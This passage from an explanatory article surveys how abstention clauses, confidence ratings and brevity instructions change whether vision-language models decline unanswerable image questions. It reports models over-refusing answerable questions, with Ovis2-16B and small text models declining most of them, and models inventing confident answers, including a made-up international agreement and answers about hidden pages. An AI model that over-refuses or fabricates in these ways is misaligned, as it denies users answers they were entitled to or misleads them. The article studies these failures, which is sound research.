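| | With abstention clause | 67.24% | 14.52% | 9.56% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Brevity only | 69.76% | 9.20% | 6.72% |
| | With abstention clause | 69.30% | 25.44% | 18.06% |
| InternVL3-8B | Brevity only | 69.84% | 14.80% | 10.88% |
| | With abstention clause | 67.26% | 55.22% | 35.90% |
| Ovis2-16B | Brevity only | 69.56% | 12.18% | 8.68% |
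| | With abstention clause | 29.44% | 94.40% | 26.58% |

Without the abstention clause, all four models answered just under 70% of the answerable questions correctly and declined between 9% and 15% of the unanswerable ones. Adding the clause affected them very differently. LLaVA-1.5-7B's results hardly changed. InternVL3-8B declined nearly four times as many unanswerable questions and lost only 2.6 points on the answerable ones, which is roughly what a developer would hope for. Ovis2-16B declined almost all of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by 40 points, and its dual accuracy ended up below that of InternVL3-8B.

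A developer could not have predicted this collapse from Ovis2-16B's earlier results. On MM-UPD, the added instruction lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions by 0.02 points. The questions, the format and the wording of the instruction all differed from MM-UPD's, so it isn't clear which of these differences caused the collapse.

With the clause in place, each model's dual accuracy is also close to the product of its other two accuracies. For InternVL3-8B, the product of 67.26% and 55.22% is 37.1%, and the measured dual accuracy is 35.90%. The other three models are within about a percentage point of their products. This is what would happen if models that answered the answerable question in a pair correctly were no more likely to recognize that the other question was unanswerable.

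An experiment on another 2,500 pairs, from the TDIUC dataset, used the same two prompts and had a similar pattern with larger numbers. The unanswerable questions came from the dataset's "absurd" category. With the abstention clause, InternVL3-8B declined 95.28% of them, up from 14.04%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89.06% to 84.70%. Its dual accuracy rose from 12.42% to 80.80%, the best result for a plain abstention clause in any of these experiments. Ovis2-16B again declined nearly every unanswerable question (99.92%) and lost about 40 points on the answerable ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B again barely changed, from 10.50% to 13.46%. A model's response to the clause therefore seems fairly stable, at least for one wording and one question format, but the size of its gain depends heavily on how hard it is to notice that the evidence is missing.

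LLaVA-1.5's poor result is surprising because a nearly identical sentence worked well on it in the VizWiz test described earlier. That sentence asked for the reply "Unanswerable" instead of "I cannot answer". The shorter phrase may be easier to produce for a model that has just been told to answer in a single word. But the difference between the datasets may matter more. Many VizWiz photos are blurred or badly framed, whereas RGQA's unanswerable questions often differ from answerable ones by only a word. Nobody seems to have tested both phrases on the same questions, which would show whether the wording made the difference.

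### A clause with threats in it

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, on their benchmark, MM-AQA. It has 2,079 questions, a little under half of which are unanswerable. The benchmark consists of 553 science and engineering problems with a figure and 1,526 questions about long documents such as reports and papers.

The researchers made a question unanswerable by choosing, from 22 alterations, the one that would destroy the evidence needed to answer it. One original question asks the model to name a numbered structure in an anatomical drawing of a leg. In the altered version, black rectangles cover most of the drawing. The researchers darkened or blurred other figures until nothing was legible. In some cases they kept the picture and changed the question so that it asked about something not in the picture or allowed two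 equally good answers. In the documents, they hid pages, corrupted numbers, or added a note that contradicted the text.

Two vision-language models then examined every altered question. If both could still answer it and justify the answer, the researchers altered it again or dropped it. Three human annotators checked a sample of 400 questions and confirmed 98% of those the filter had accepted as unanswerable. The filter somewhat favours questions that vision-language models can recognise as unanswerable, and the two filtering models came from the same families as the models under test. High abstention figures are therefore easier to reach here than on MoHoBench, whose filter had the opposite bias.

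The standard system prompt asked the model for an explanation followed by a final answer and didn't mention declining. The researchers compared this with a version that added what they call the extreme abstain clause. The clause begins with the warning that "Any wrong answer that you generate can have extreme negative impacts" and the claim that, if the model makes mistakes, "I will be imprisoned and fined for creating a subpar QA system". It then tells the model to "answer the question only if you are super confident" and, if unsure, to "just say 'I Don't Know'".

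| Questions | Model | Answerable accuracy, no clause | Answerable accuracy, with clause | Unanswerable accuracy, no clause | Unanswerable accuracy, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 64.6% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.9% | 61.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 58.2% | 59.8% | 3.6% | 37.9% |
| Science and engineering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 59.7% | 1.2% | 41.7% |
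| | GPT-5 | 68.3% | 61.8% | 4.9% | 37.2% |
| | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 50.0% | 47.3% | 4.0% | 18.2% |

Without the clause, all three models answered nearly everything. GPT-5 declined only 2% of the unanswerable document questions, even though the researchers had hidden or damaged the pages it needed to answer them. With the clause, it declined more than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly declined about 370 more document questions with the clause, but gave about 23 fewer correct answers.

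Most of the losses on answerable questions are small enough to be due to chance. The standard error is about 1.7 points for each document figure and 2.8 for each science figure. The largest loss is GPT-5's 6.5 points on the science problems, which is more than the "1-5%" loss stated in the paper's text.

These results are much more encouraging than those for Ovis2-16B, but the two experiments differ in more than the models. MM-AQA let the model write an explanation before answering, while the RGQA prompt asked for a word or phrase. The MM-AQA clause is also far longer and more dramatic.

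### Which words make the difference

The extreme abstain clause includes at least three parts, which are a warning about the consequences of a wrong answer, a condition about confidence, and a refusal phrase. Madhusudhan and colleagues always added or removed them together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. Knowing this would help developers, since few want text about imprisonment in a commercial product.

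Another prompt in the same study told the models to reason step by step, "avoid unsupported assumptions" and base their reasoning "strictly on the given inputs", but didn't mention declining. It made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.6% of the unanswerable science problems with it and 1.2% without it. A different prompt had a large effect without mentioning terrible consequences. It told Sonnet to set out what evidence was present and what was missing, then decide whether to answer or abstain. On the science problems, Sonnet declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions with this prompt, compared with 41.7% under the extreme clause, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 64.3% instead of 59.7%. On the documents, it also declined more unanswerable questions (82.8%), but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped to 46.4%.

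The clearest evidence of how each part of such a prompt affects abstention comes from text-only models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The prompt stated a scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, for instance, the model was to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and an abstention would earn 0.75 of the credit for a right answer. With this rule alone, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. The average rose to 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

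Changing the stakes had no comparable effect. When Moon raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make a careful model abstain much more often. The models were evidently responding to the offer of a particular reply and hardly at all to the threshold.

All of Moon's questions had answers, and when the models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% right. A model that abstains on 91% of such questions declines many that it could have answered correctly. The added line both names a refusal phrase and forbids anything except that phrase or a bare answer. The phrase alone might have had a weaker effect. The specimen prompt also combines a request for concise answers with a fixed refusal phrase, "cannot be found".

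Naming a way to decline doesn't always work, however. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), text-only models could answer or reply "ABSTAIN", and the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers. The models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores on hard questions fell well below zero. Adding a sentence that told them to use their stated confidence "to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN to avoid the penalty" made almost no difference. These results differ from those for Moon's small models on whether offering a way to decline is enough, but in both cases describing the stakes achieved little, which makes it doubtful that the threats were what made the difference in MM-AQA.

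Small changes in the wording of an instruction can affect how often a model abstains, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B largely failed to follow an instruction, written for GPT-4o, to abstain below a given level of confidence. Its abstention rate stayed below 5% until the required confidence reached 80%, and above that it was only 34.4%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the required confidence was 100%, so that the model should have abstained on practically every question, 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%, and the best reached 100%. A developer who finds that one wording has no effect may therefore still get the model to abstain with another.

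Models sometimes seem to choose a refusal phrase regardless of what it means. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on text questions that had answers but also offered "Unknown" as an option, and found that they chose it too often. When the researchers replaced the word with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", which mean nothing in that position, models chose those at rates within 6.2 points of the original. Without the extra option, the models answered between 52.5% and 83.4% of the same questions correctly. The lower figure is little better than guessing if the choice is between true and false, but the upper one means that some models were abstaining on questions they could mostly answer.

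*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) compared two wordings of a refusal option, keeping everything else the same. Fauzan and Surya added artificial fog of increasing thickness to 1,000 photos and asked five small models (Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B, InternVL3.5-2B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and Gemma-4-E2B) to identify an object inside a red box. The models could choose one of four possible objects or a fifth option, which read either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

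As the fog thickened, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres, depending on the model. With the option that mentioned the unclear image, abstention reached its own halfway point slightly sooner, at 1.1 to 1.6 times that visibility. With "I don't know", one model's abstention lagged, reaching halfway only after visibility had dropped about a third below the point where its accuracy had. Fauzan and Surya list among their contributions that abstention keeps pace with accuracy "only when its wording names the reason", but that is too strong, because only one of the five models lagged with "I don't know".

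Still, the experiment gives some support to a clause that says what might be wrong with the picture. The support is limited because the helpful phrase mentioned an unclear image and the images were unclear, so it had the same advantage as the tailored instructions in MM-UPD. A well-lit photograph of the front of a packet is clear even if it doesn't show the answer. A clause that covers several cases might help there. For example, He and Chen's prompt for judging a question before answering it lists information that is "missing, occluded, unanswerable, or ambiguous".

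A prompt can make a model refuse more often even if it never mentions refusing. Hasanov and colleagues tested a system prompt that introduced the model as an assistant for questions about images and included the instruction "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer." It gave no refusal phrase and no explicit permission to decline. On UNK-VQA, a set of questions in which either the image or the wording has been tampered with, accuracy rose substantially on unanswerable questions but collapsed on answerable ones. On MM-UPD, average dual accuracy improved, but the researchers think the model had become more cautious overall, not better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The LM Studio preset contains a similar ban. A developer might add such a line as a harmless precaution against hallucination, not expecting the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

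### Whether prompting is enough

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that good abstention requires training for that purpose, "rather than better prompting or more agents". In their tests, even with the extreme clause, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 58% of the unanswerable science problems and GPT-5 answered 63%. Those rates are far too high for a product where one invented figure could hurt somebody.

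But the study didn't train any models, so it provides no evidence that training would do better. It also tested only one clause of this kind, and its prompt about present and missing evidence beat that clause on the science problems. The paper's text also makes the clause look weaker than it was. According to the text, all three models still answered most of the unanswerable questions, but the tables show that on documents Sonnet answered 29% of them and GPT-5 answered 47%. A rise from 2.0% to 53.5% is large for one paragraph of instructions.

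Moon's experiment suggests a more serious objection, that the clause may only make a model decline more of everything. The MM-AQA tables allow a check, because they give the share of all questions on which each model abstained, and subtracting the correct abstentions leaves the over-refusals. On the documents, Sonnet's over-refusals rose from about 2% of the answerable questions to about 9%, while its correct abstentions rose from 17% to 71% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5's over-refusals rose from about 1% to 7%. Both models were declining selectively. Their accuracy on answerable questions also fell by less than their over-refusals rose, so they must have been getting a good part of the newly declined answerable questions wrong before. Declining those still counts as over-refusal, but a user loses little by it.

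Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the models had some sense of their own uncertainty but did not act on it. That interpretation is consistent with these numbers and with the gap He and Chen found between judging and declining. For these models, the right instruction closes much of that gap on documents but less of it on science problems.

In contrast, Ovis2-16B declined 94% of the unanswerable questions on RGQA but also declined between about 40% and 71% of the answerable ones. The upper figure counts every answerable question it failed to answer correctly as a refusal, and the lower one assumes that the clause caused no new wrong answers. The model still refused unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, but the difference was too small to be of much use in a product. The sentence that caused these refusals was milder and more sensible than anything in the MM-AQA clause.

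## The cost: declining questions that have an answer

An instruction to decline unanswerable questions can prevent invented answers, but it can also make the model decline questions that have an answer. If a model answers only when its internal estimate of how well the photo supports an answer is above a threshold, the instruction may cause both effects just by raising that threshold.

A model that rates ten photos this way might give scores of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3 to five photos of the backs of packets, and 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1 to five photos of the fronts. With a threshold of 0, it answers all ten. At 2.5, it declines three fronts and still answers every back. At 4.5, it declines four fronts and one back, and at 6.5, it declines all five fronts and two backs. Raising the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the model gets no better at telling fronts from backs. To decline every front and no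 backs, it would have to score every back higher than every front.

Real models may not behave this simply, but some of the earlier results are consistent with this description. For example, the explicit judgment prompt that He and Chen used made models flag far more of the unanswerable questions but also reject more of the answerable ones.

A prompt can also do more than change the threshold for answering. On the science problems used by Madhusudhan and colleagues, the prompt about present and missing evidence beat the extreme abstain clause on both answerable and unanswerable questions, which raising the threshold can't do. On documents, its extra refusals came with lower accuracy on answerable questions, as a higher threshold would produce.

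### How many questions must be unanswerable

Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends partly on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Let *u* now stand for the share of questions that are unanswerable. Then

overall success = (1 − *u*) × answerable accuracy + *u* × unanswerable accuracy.

If the clause lowers answerable accuracy by *L* points and raises unanswerable accuracy by *G* points, it improves overall success when *uG* is greater than (1 − *u*)*L*. Rearranged, the condition is

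*u* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

The RGQA test by Vardi and colleagues gives both numbers for six models. For InternVL3-8B, *L* is 69.84 − 67.26 = 2.58 and *G* is 55.22 − 14.80 = 40.42, so the break-even share is 2.58 / 43.00, or 6.0%.

| Model | Answerable accuracy lost (points) | Unanswerable accuracy gained (points) | Break-even share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | none (rose by 1.80) | 4.62 | 0% |
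| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.46 | 16.24 | 2.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.58 | 40.42 | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 4.70 | 20.86 | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.16 | 3.44 | 25.2% |
| Ovis2-16B | 40.12 | 82.22 | 32.8% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has a high break-even share because the clause helped it so little, and changes that small could be largely due to chance. The figures for the two strongest models look more reliable. On the TDIUC questions, InternVL3-8B breaks even at 5.1% and Ovis2-16B at 31.2%, close to their RGQA results.

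In VizWiz, a collection of real questions from blind users, 28.6% of the questions were unanswerable. At that share, and with the same accuracy as on RGQA, InternVL3-8B would succeed on 54.1% of questions without the clause and 63.8% with it, while Ovis2-16B would drop from 53.1% to 48.0%. If only 2% of questions were unanswerable, as might be the case for a program that reads scanned invoices, even InternVL3-8B would do slightly worse with the clause. These estimates are rough because accuracy on blurred phone photos or invoices will differ from accuracy on RGQA. A developer can replace them with figures measured on a few hundred of the product's own questions.

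### When a wrong answer is worse than a refusal

The success formula weights a needless refusal and an invented figure equally, but for someone on a low-salt diet, the invented figure is worse. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a needless refusal, the break-even share becomes *L* / (*L* + *cG*). This assumes that the clause's only effect on answerable questions is to turn some correct answers into refusals. With *c* = 3, the clause is worth including for Ovis2-16B once 14.0% of questions are unanswerable, and for InternVL3-8B once 2.1% are. With *c* = 10, the shares fall to 4.7% and 0.6%.

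That assumption is unfavourable to the clause, because a model that declines more answerable questions will probably decline some that it would have got wrong. At the other extreme, all of Ovis2-16B's failures on answerable questions were refusals with the clause (70.56% of the questions) and wrong answers without it (30.44%). In that case, the clause reduces total harm even when every question is answerable, provided a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a refusal.

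The published accuracies don't show which extreme is nearer the truth, because they don't separate wrong answers from refusals. The difference matters because Ovis2-16B's many refusals might be reasonable in an app that reads medicine labels but would make an app for sorting holiday photos useless.

### Stating the required confidence

A developer could also put the threshold in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for tests of language models. Its instruction tells the model to answer "only if you are > t confident", where *t* is a number such as 0.75. The instruction also states that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9.

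The penalty makes the scoring agree with the instruction. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than the zero for "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *t*. If a model is 60% confident in its reading of a blurred sodium figure, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points at *t* = 0.5. At *t* = 0.75 it is −0.6 points, so the model should decline.

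For an image question, *p* must account for both the risk that the photo doesn't contain the answer and the risk that the model misreads it. Suppose a model reads 70% of answerable photos correctly but cannot tell them from unanswerable ones. About 71% of VizWiz questions are answerable, so each of the model's answers has a probability of about 0.71 × 0.70 = 0.5 of being right. If *t* is 0.75, the model should decline every question, including those it would have answered correctly. Perfect reading alone would raise the probability only to 0.71, and perfect detection of unanswerable questions alone would raise it only to 0.70, so the model would have to improve at both before it should answer any question.

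Tests on text suggest that such scoring rules have little effect on models that haven't been trained to follow them. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed abstention and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score far higher by declining them all.

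Evidence from Mohamadi and colleagues, and from Moon's experiment with small models, suggests that raising the stated penalty for an error has little effect on how often a model declines. Mohamadi and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. This is too sweeping for images, given how much the extreme abstain clause raised correct refusals in MM-AQA.

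Training can change this. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a text model, with a different confidence target in each prompt. They traced the failure of an earlier attempt by other researchers to the way the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm samples several replies to a question and divides their rewards by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a loss of 9 points has the same effect on training as a loss of 1.

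Without the division, and with rewards rescaled so that high targets didn't dominate training, the model learned to follow the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target of 90%. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the target from a low level removed many wrong answers and hardly any correct ones.

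No published study seems to have tested a numerical confidence target with images. The closest instruction tested is the extreme abstain clause, which tells the model to answer only if it is "super confident" and gives no number. Developers therefore have little reason to expect "answer only if you are 90% sure" to produce different results from "answer only if you are 60% sure" in an image prompt.

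### Asking for a confidence rating

Software, rather than the model, can apply the threshold. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, then treated every answer at or below a cutoff as a refusal. The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the extreme abstain clause. The over-refusal figures follow from the published abstention rates.

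| Questions | Ratings treated as refusals | Answerable accuracy | Unanswerable accuracy | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 66.8% | 26.1% | 2% |
| | 1 to 2 | 66.7% | 42.5% | 3% |
| | 1 to 3 | 65.7% | 52.7% | 6% |
| | 1 to 4 | 60.1% | 76.6% | 19% |
| Science and engineering | 1 | 60.7% | 5.5% | 0% |
| | 1 to 2 | 59.3% | 14.2% | 3% |
| | 1 to 3 | 57.7% | 26.5% | 8% |
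| | 1 to 4 | 47.7% | 58.9% | 34% |

On documents, the ratings separate answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Accepting only answers rated 5 rejects three-quarters of the unanswerable questions and lowers accuracy on the answerable ones by less than seven points compared with the loosest cutoff. On the science problems, the same cutoff rejects fewer unanswerable questions and a third of the answerable ones. The model gave high ratings to almost everything there, even when the researchers had masked or blurred the drawing.

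The best cutoff differed between the two sets. The researchers used a summary statistic in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest at the strictest cutoff for documents (0.368) and at the loosest for science problems (0.113). They picked these cutoffs using the test questions, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

Even a rating of 5 was weak evidence that an answer was right. About 60% of the document answers rated 5 were correct, and about 47% of the science answers, if every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Nearly half the questions in these sets are unanswerable, which lowers the figures. On the answerable questions alone, the figures were about 75% and 72%. A developer who wants 90% of accepted answers to be right couldn't achieve that by choosing a cutoff on this scale.

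Ratings can still replace the alarming language of the extreme clause for some models. With a cutoff of 3, GPT-5 declined 58.6% of the unanswerable document questions and answered 61.7% of the answerable ones correctly, slightly better on both counts than under the clause. Qwen 2.5-32B-VL declined only 13.6% this way, compared with 37.9% under the clause.

### Reducing needless refusals

In 2024, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues published *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, on reducing unnecessary abstention in vision-language models. Selective prediction is the older name for letting a model answer only some questions. Later work has looked at what makes a model too cautious, and much of the evidence comes from training.

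One cause of needless refusals is a training reward that doesn't penalize them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a text model to decline unanswerable questions and varied the penalty for declining answerable ones. Without the penalty, the model did best on unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply and its false refusals rose. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy on answerable questions and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5, while performance on unanswerable questions stayed strong.

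Harsh penalties for errors can also stop a model from answering at all. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a text model answered a set of school mathematics problems correctly 70.1% of the time before training, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model stopped answering within 80 training steps, although it had still been right on 77% to 80% of the problems it attempted. Its abstentions did not depend only on how often it got each problem right, so it may have declined some easy problems along with the hard ones.

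An abstention clause is often just as one-sided, discouraging guesses without discouraging the model from declining answerable questions. The basic prompt in MM-AQA did include an instruction to answer: "If you can clearly answer the question, give a direct answer." The RGQA prompt, under which Ovis2-16B declined so many answerable questions, had no such line. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether adding one helps, but this would be easy to test.

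A prompt also has no setting for finely adjusting how readily the model declines, so a developer with only a prompt has to reword it and measure again. Vardi and colleagues built such a setting for a small trained add-on that gives the model an extra signal about whether the question fits the image. They blend the signal with random noise, and the setting controls its strength from 0 to 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-UPD, lowering the setting from 1 to 0.7 raised accuracy on answerable questions from 59.7% to 62.3% and lowered accuracy on unanswerable ones from 80.3% to 69.1%. Hasanov and colleagues instead limit over-refusal by changing the model's internal state more strongly when the model already shows signs of abstaining.

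### Replies more useful than "cannot be found"

Another way to deal with over-refusal is to make refusals easier to recover from. If the model responds, "This is the front of the packet. The sodium content is usually on the back", the user can photograph the back in seconds. If the photo does show the nutrition table, a sighted user can see that the response is wrong and ask again.

The abstention clause could ask for this directly: 'If the answer is not there, reply "cannot be found", then say what is missing and what photo would show it.' Software can still search for the fixed phrase. Examples in the prompt may help too. *Abstain-R1* reports that adding examples to the prompt of Qwen2.5 32B, a text model, raised its score for clarifying after a refusal from 30.7 to 60.1. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.9% to 70.8%, and its false refusals rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. The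 7B version's clarification score rose from 2.3 to 36.7, though it refused unanswerable questions no more often than before, so explaining a refusal seems to be partly separate from deciding to refuse.

However, a model's reason for declining can also be unsupported. He and Chen report that earlier methods for improving abstention can still produce generic refusals, or reasons that the image does not support. A model might say that glare covers the nutrition table when the photo shows the front of the packet. The refusal would be right, but the user would photograph the front again in better light. VAD-R labels each unanswerable question with the type of evidence missing, so researchers can check the reason as well as the refusal. The extreme abstain clause in MM-AQA also told models to explain why they were unsure, but the published scores measure only whether they abstained.

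Sometimes a photo supports only part of an answer. If a user asks how much sodium is in a whole packet and the number of servings is out of frame, a good reply is "480 mg per serving; I can't see how many servings there are." Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know", but their scoring has no category for these responses. The usual tests handle partial answers badly. For example, MM-AQA's software checks for any of a long list of abstention phrases, so it could count a useful partial answer as a full refusal.

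When another photo would make the question answerable, the model can reply with a request for one, as the Be My AI prompt allows. Software can also respond to a refusal before the user sees it, perhaps by sending a sharper crop of the same image. Mohamadi and colleagues tried a simpler version with logic puzzles. They trained a text model to abstain, then repeated the question whenever it declined, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

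Those puzzles all had answers. When a photo doesn't contain the answer, each repeat gives the model another chance to invent one. If the model declines 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will decline three times in a row only 51% of the time. Asking again is safer when the second request includes new evidence, such as a photo of the back of the packet.

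## Telling the model to be brief

The specimen prompt begins with "Answer concisely", but a refusal that explains what is missing takes more words than "cannot be found". Developers have good reasons to ask for brevity. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested models on prompts that call for a short answer, and many still added context, qualifiers or restatements to simple factual replies. Across 57 models, this padding increased slightly with release date (a correlation of 0.21). A blind user who asks for a sodium figure and listens to the reply has to listen to the padding too.

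According to *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), instructions to be concise control length inconsistently across models, and a fixed word budget can lengthen answers that were already short. Software that stops the model early does shorten the text, but it can cut an answer off mid-sentence and lose a caveat that comes last.

The effect of brevity on accuracy is less clear. In some tests, models told to reply briefly stop declining unanswerable questions or correcting false premises. Other studies find far more unsupported content in long answers than in short ones, which suggests that asking for short answers should help.

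### Replying with a single letter

Multiple-choice tests often use an extreme form of the brevity clause: "Answer directly with the letter of the correct option from the given choices". Vardi and colleagues ran MM-UPD, the benchmark of multiple-choice questions made unanswerable, with and without this instruction. Neither prompt mentioned declining, but without the instruction a model could answer freely, including by saying that none of the options was right.

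| Model | Answerable accuracy, letter only | Answerable accuracy, free reply | Unanswerable accuracy, letter only | Unanswerable accuracy, free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.73% | 66.33% | 0.11% | 7.23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 73.76% | 70.30% | 0.04% | 39.35% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 78.58% | 77.12% | 0.41% | 0.92% |
| InternVL3-1B | 75.04% | 68.74% | 0.00% | 4.97% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.95% | 86.32% | 0.00% | 44.46% |
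| Ovis2-16B | 88.38% | 87.03% | 9.97% | 46.46% |

The instruction raised every model's accuracy on answerable questions by 1.4 to 6.3 points. It also eliminated nearly all abstentions by LLaVA-NeXT-13B and InternVL3-8B, and most of those by Ovis2-16B. The other three models already rarely abstained without it.

InternVL3-8B scored 0.00%, but it may still have declined under some orderings of the options, because the test gives credit only if the model declines under every ordering. However, a model that follows the instruction can't decline at all, because no letter stands for "none of these". The zero therefore shows that InternVL3-8B follows instructions well, but doesn't show whether it noticed the fault in the question.

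Ovis2-16B kept some of its score on questions whose options were missing or unsuitable, but its score on questions with mismatched images fell from 46.35% to 0.56%. The grading may explain part of the difference, because replies to the first two kinds of question also get credit for giving the correct answer that the researchers had removed.

Miyai and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had seen the same effect in preliminary experiments. They report "significantly worse" results on unanswerable questions with the letter-only prompt but give no figures, and they left that instruction out of their no-hint prompt. They did use it to measure each model's best accuracy on ordinary questions, because it tends to raise that score. A developer who tunes a prompt only on answerable questions would probably keep it for the same reason.

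Dropping the letter-only instruction lowers InternVL3-8B's score by 2.63 points on answerable questions and raises it by 44.46 points on unanswerable ones. According to the break-even formula from the discussion of over-refusal, the instruction therefore lowers overall success once more than 5.6% of questions are unanswerable. For Ovis2-16B, the threshold is 3.6%.

Similar restrictions occur outside multiple-choice tests. If an app stores the sodium content in a database and tells the model to reply with only a number, the model has no permitted way to report that the photo shows only the front of the packet.

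"Answer concisely" is a much looser instruction, since a model can follow it by replying "cannot be found". The closest test of a looser instruction on open image questions is by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its rate of unsupported answers on black and wrong images. The instruction allowed the model to decline in a few words, but it mostly gave unsupported answers instead.

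*VisionTrap* showed with GPT-4o that a list of options can suppress abstention too. Without the options, LLaVA switched from answering every question to declining every question, so a freer format can also produce indiscriminate refusals.

### Brief answers to questions with false premises

The best-known evidence against brevity instructions comes from text-only tests. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions based mostly on satirical news in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. No such plan exists, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments. A good reply would say that there is no such plan or that the model doesn't know of one.

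The researchers compared neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with prompts that asked for an answer that was brief, concise or "in a few words". Three of the 17 models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged each reply by majority vote. When asked for short answers, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 Max showed no significant change.

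In a blog post, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard, the company behind the benchmark, argues that telling models to be brief can reduce accuracy because rebutting a false claim usually takes a longer explanation. A model that has to be brief must then either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful. Dora also writes that models told to be brief "consistently prioritize brevity over accuracy", but this is too strong because six of the 17 models showed no significant effect.

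Lack of space can't be the whole explanation either, since "That never happened" is three words long and would fit any of the short prompts. Three of the four short English prompts include the words "must answer", compared with only one of the four neutral ones, so some of the drop could come from the order to answer rather than the order to be brief. Pressure of this kind seems to matter for images as well. In *Tone Matters* (2026), hallucinations became markedly more severe in every vision-language model tested when the prompt's intensity rose from the first level to the second.

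The comparison has other limits. Each model answered 446 questions with short prompts and 430 with neutral ones, so the two sets don't match question for question. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study deliberately left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their answer. A reasoning model might detect a false premise in those steps even if its final answer has to be short.

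Unlike Phare's questions, many unanswerable image questions also contain no false claim to rebut. If a user asks for the sodium content but photographs the front of the packet, the model only has to say that the figure isn't visible, which takes fewer words than a rebuttal. Phare is more relevant to a question such as "How much sodium is in this soup?" asked about a photo of a cereal box.

### Why long answers contain more errors

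The case for brevity looks strongest in medicine. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked three questions about each, for 15,408 replies. Replies with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, and clean ones averaged 402. Flagging every reply longer than 745 characters would have caught 68.7% of the hallucinated replies and wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean ones.

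Wang and Li count a missed finding as a hallucination, so their term covers more than unsupported content. Half of the errors were invented findings and 30% were missed findings.

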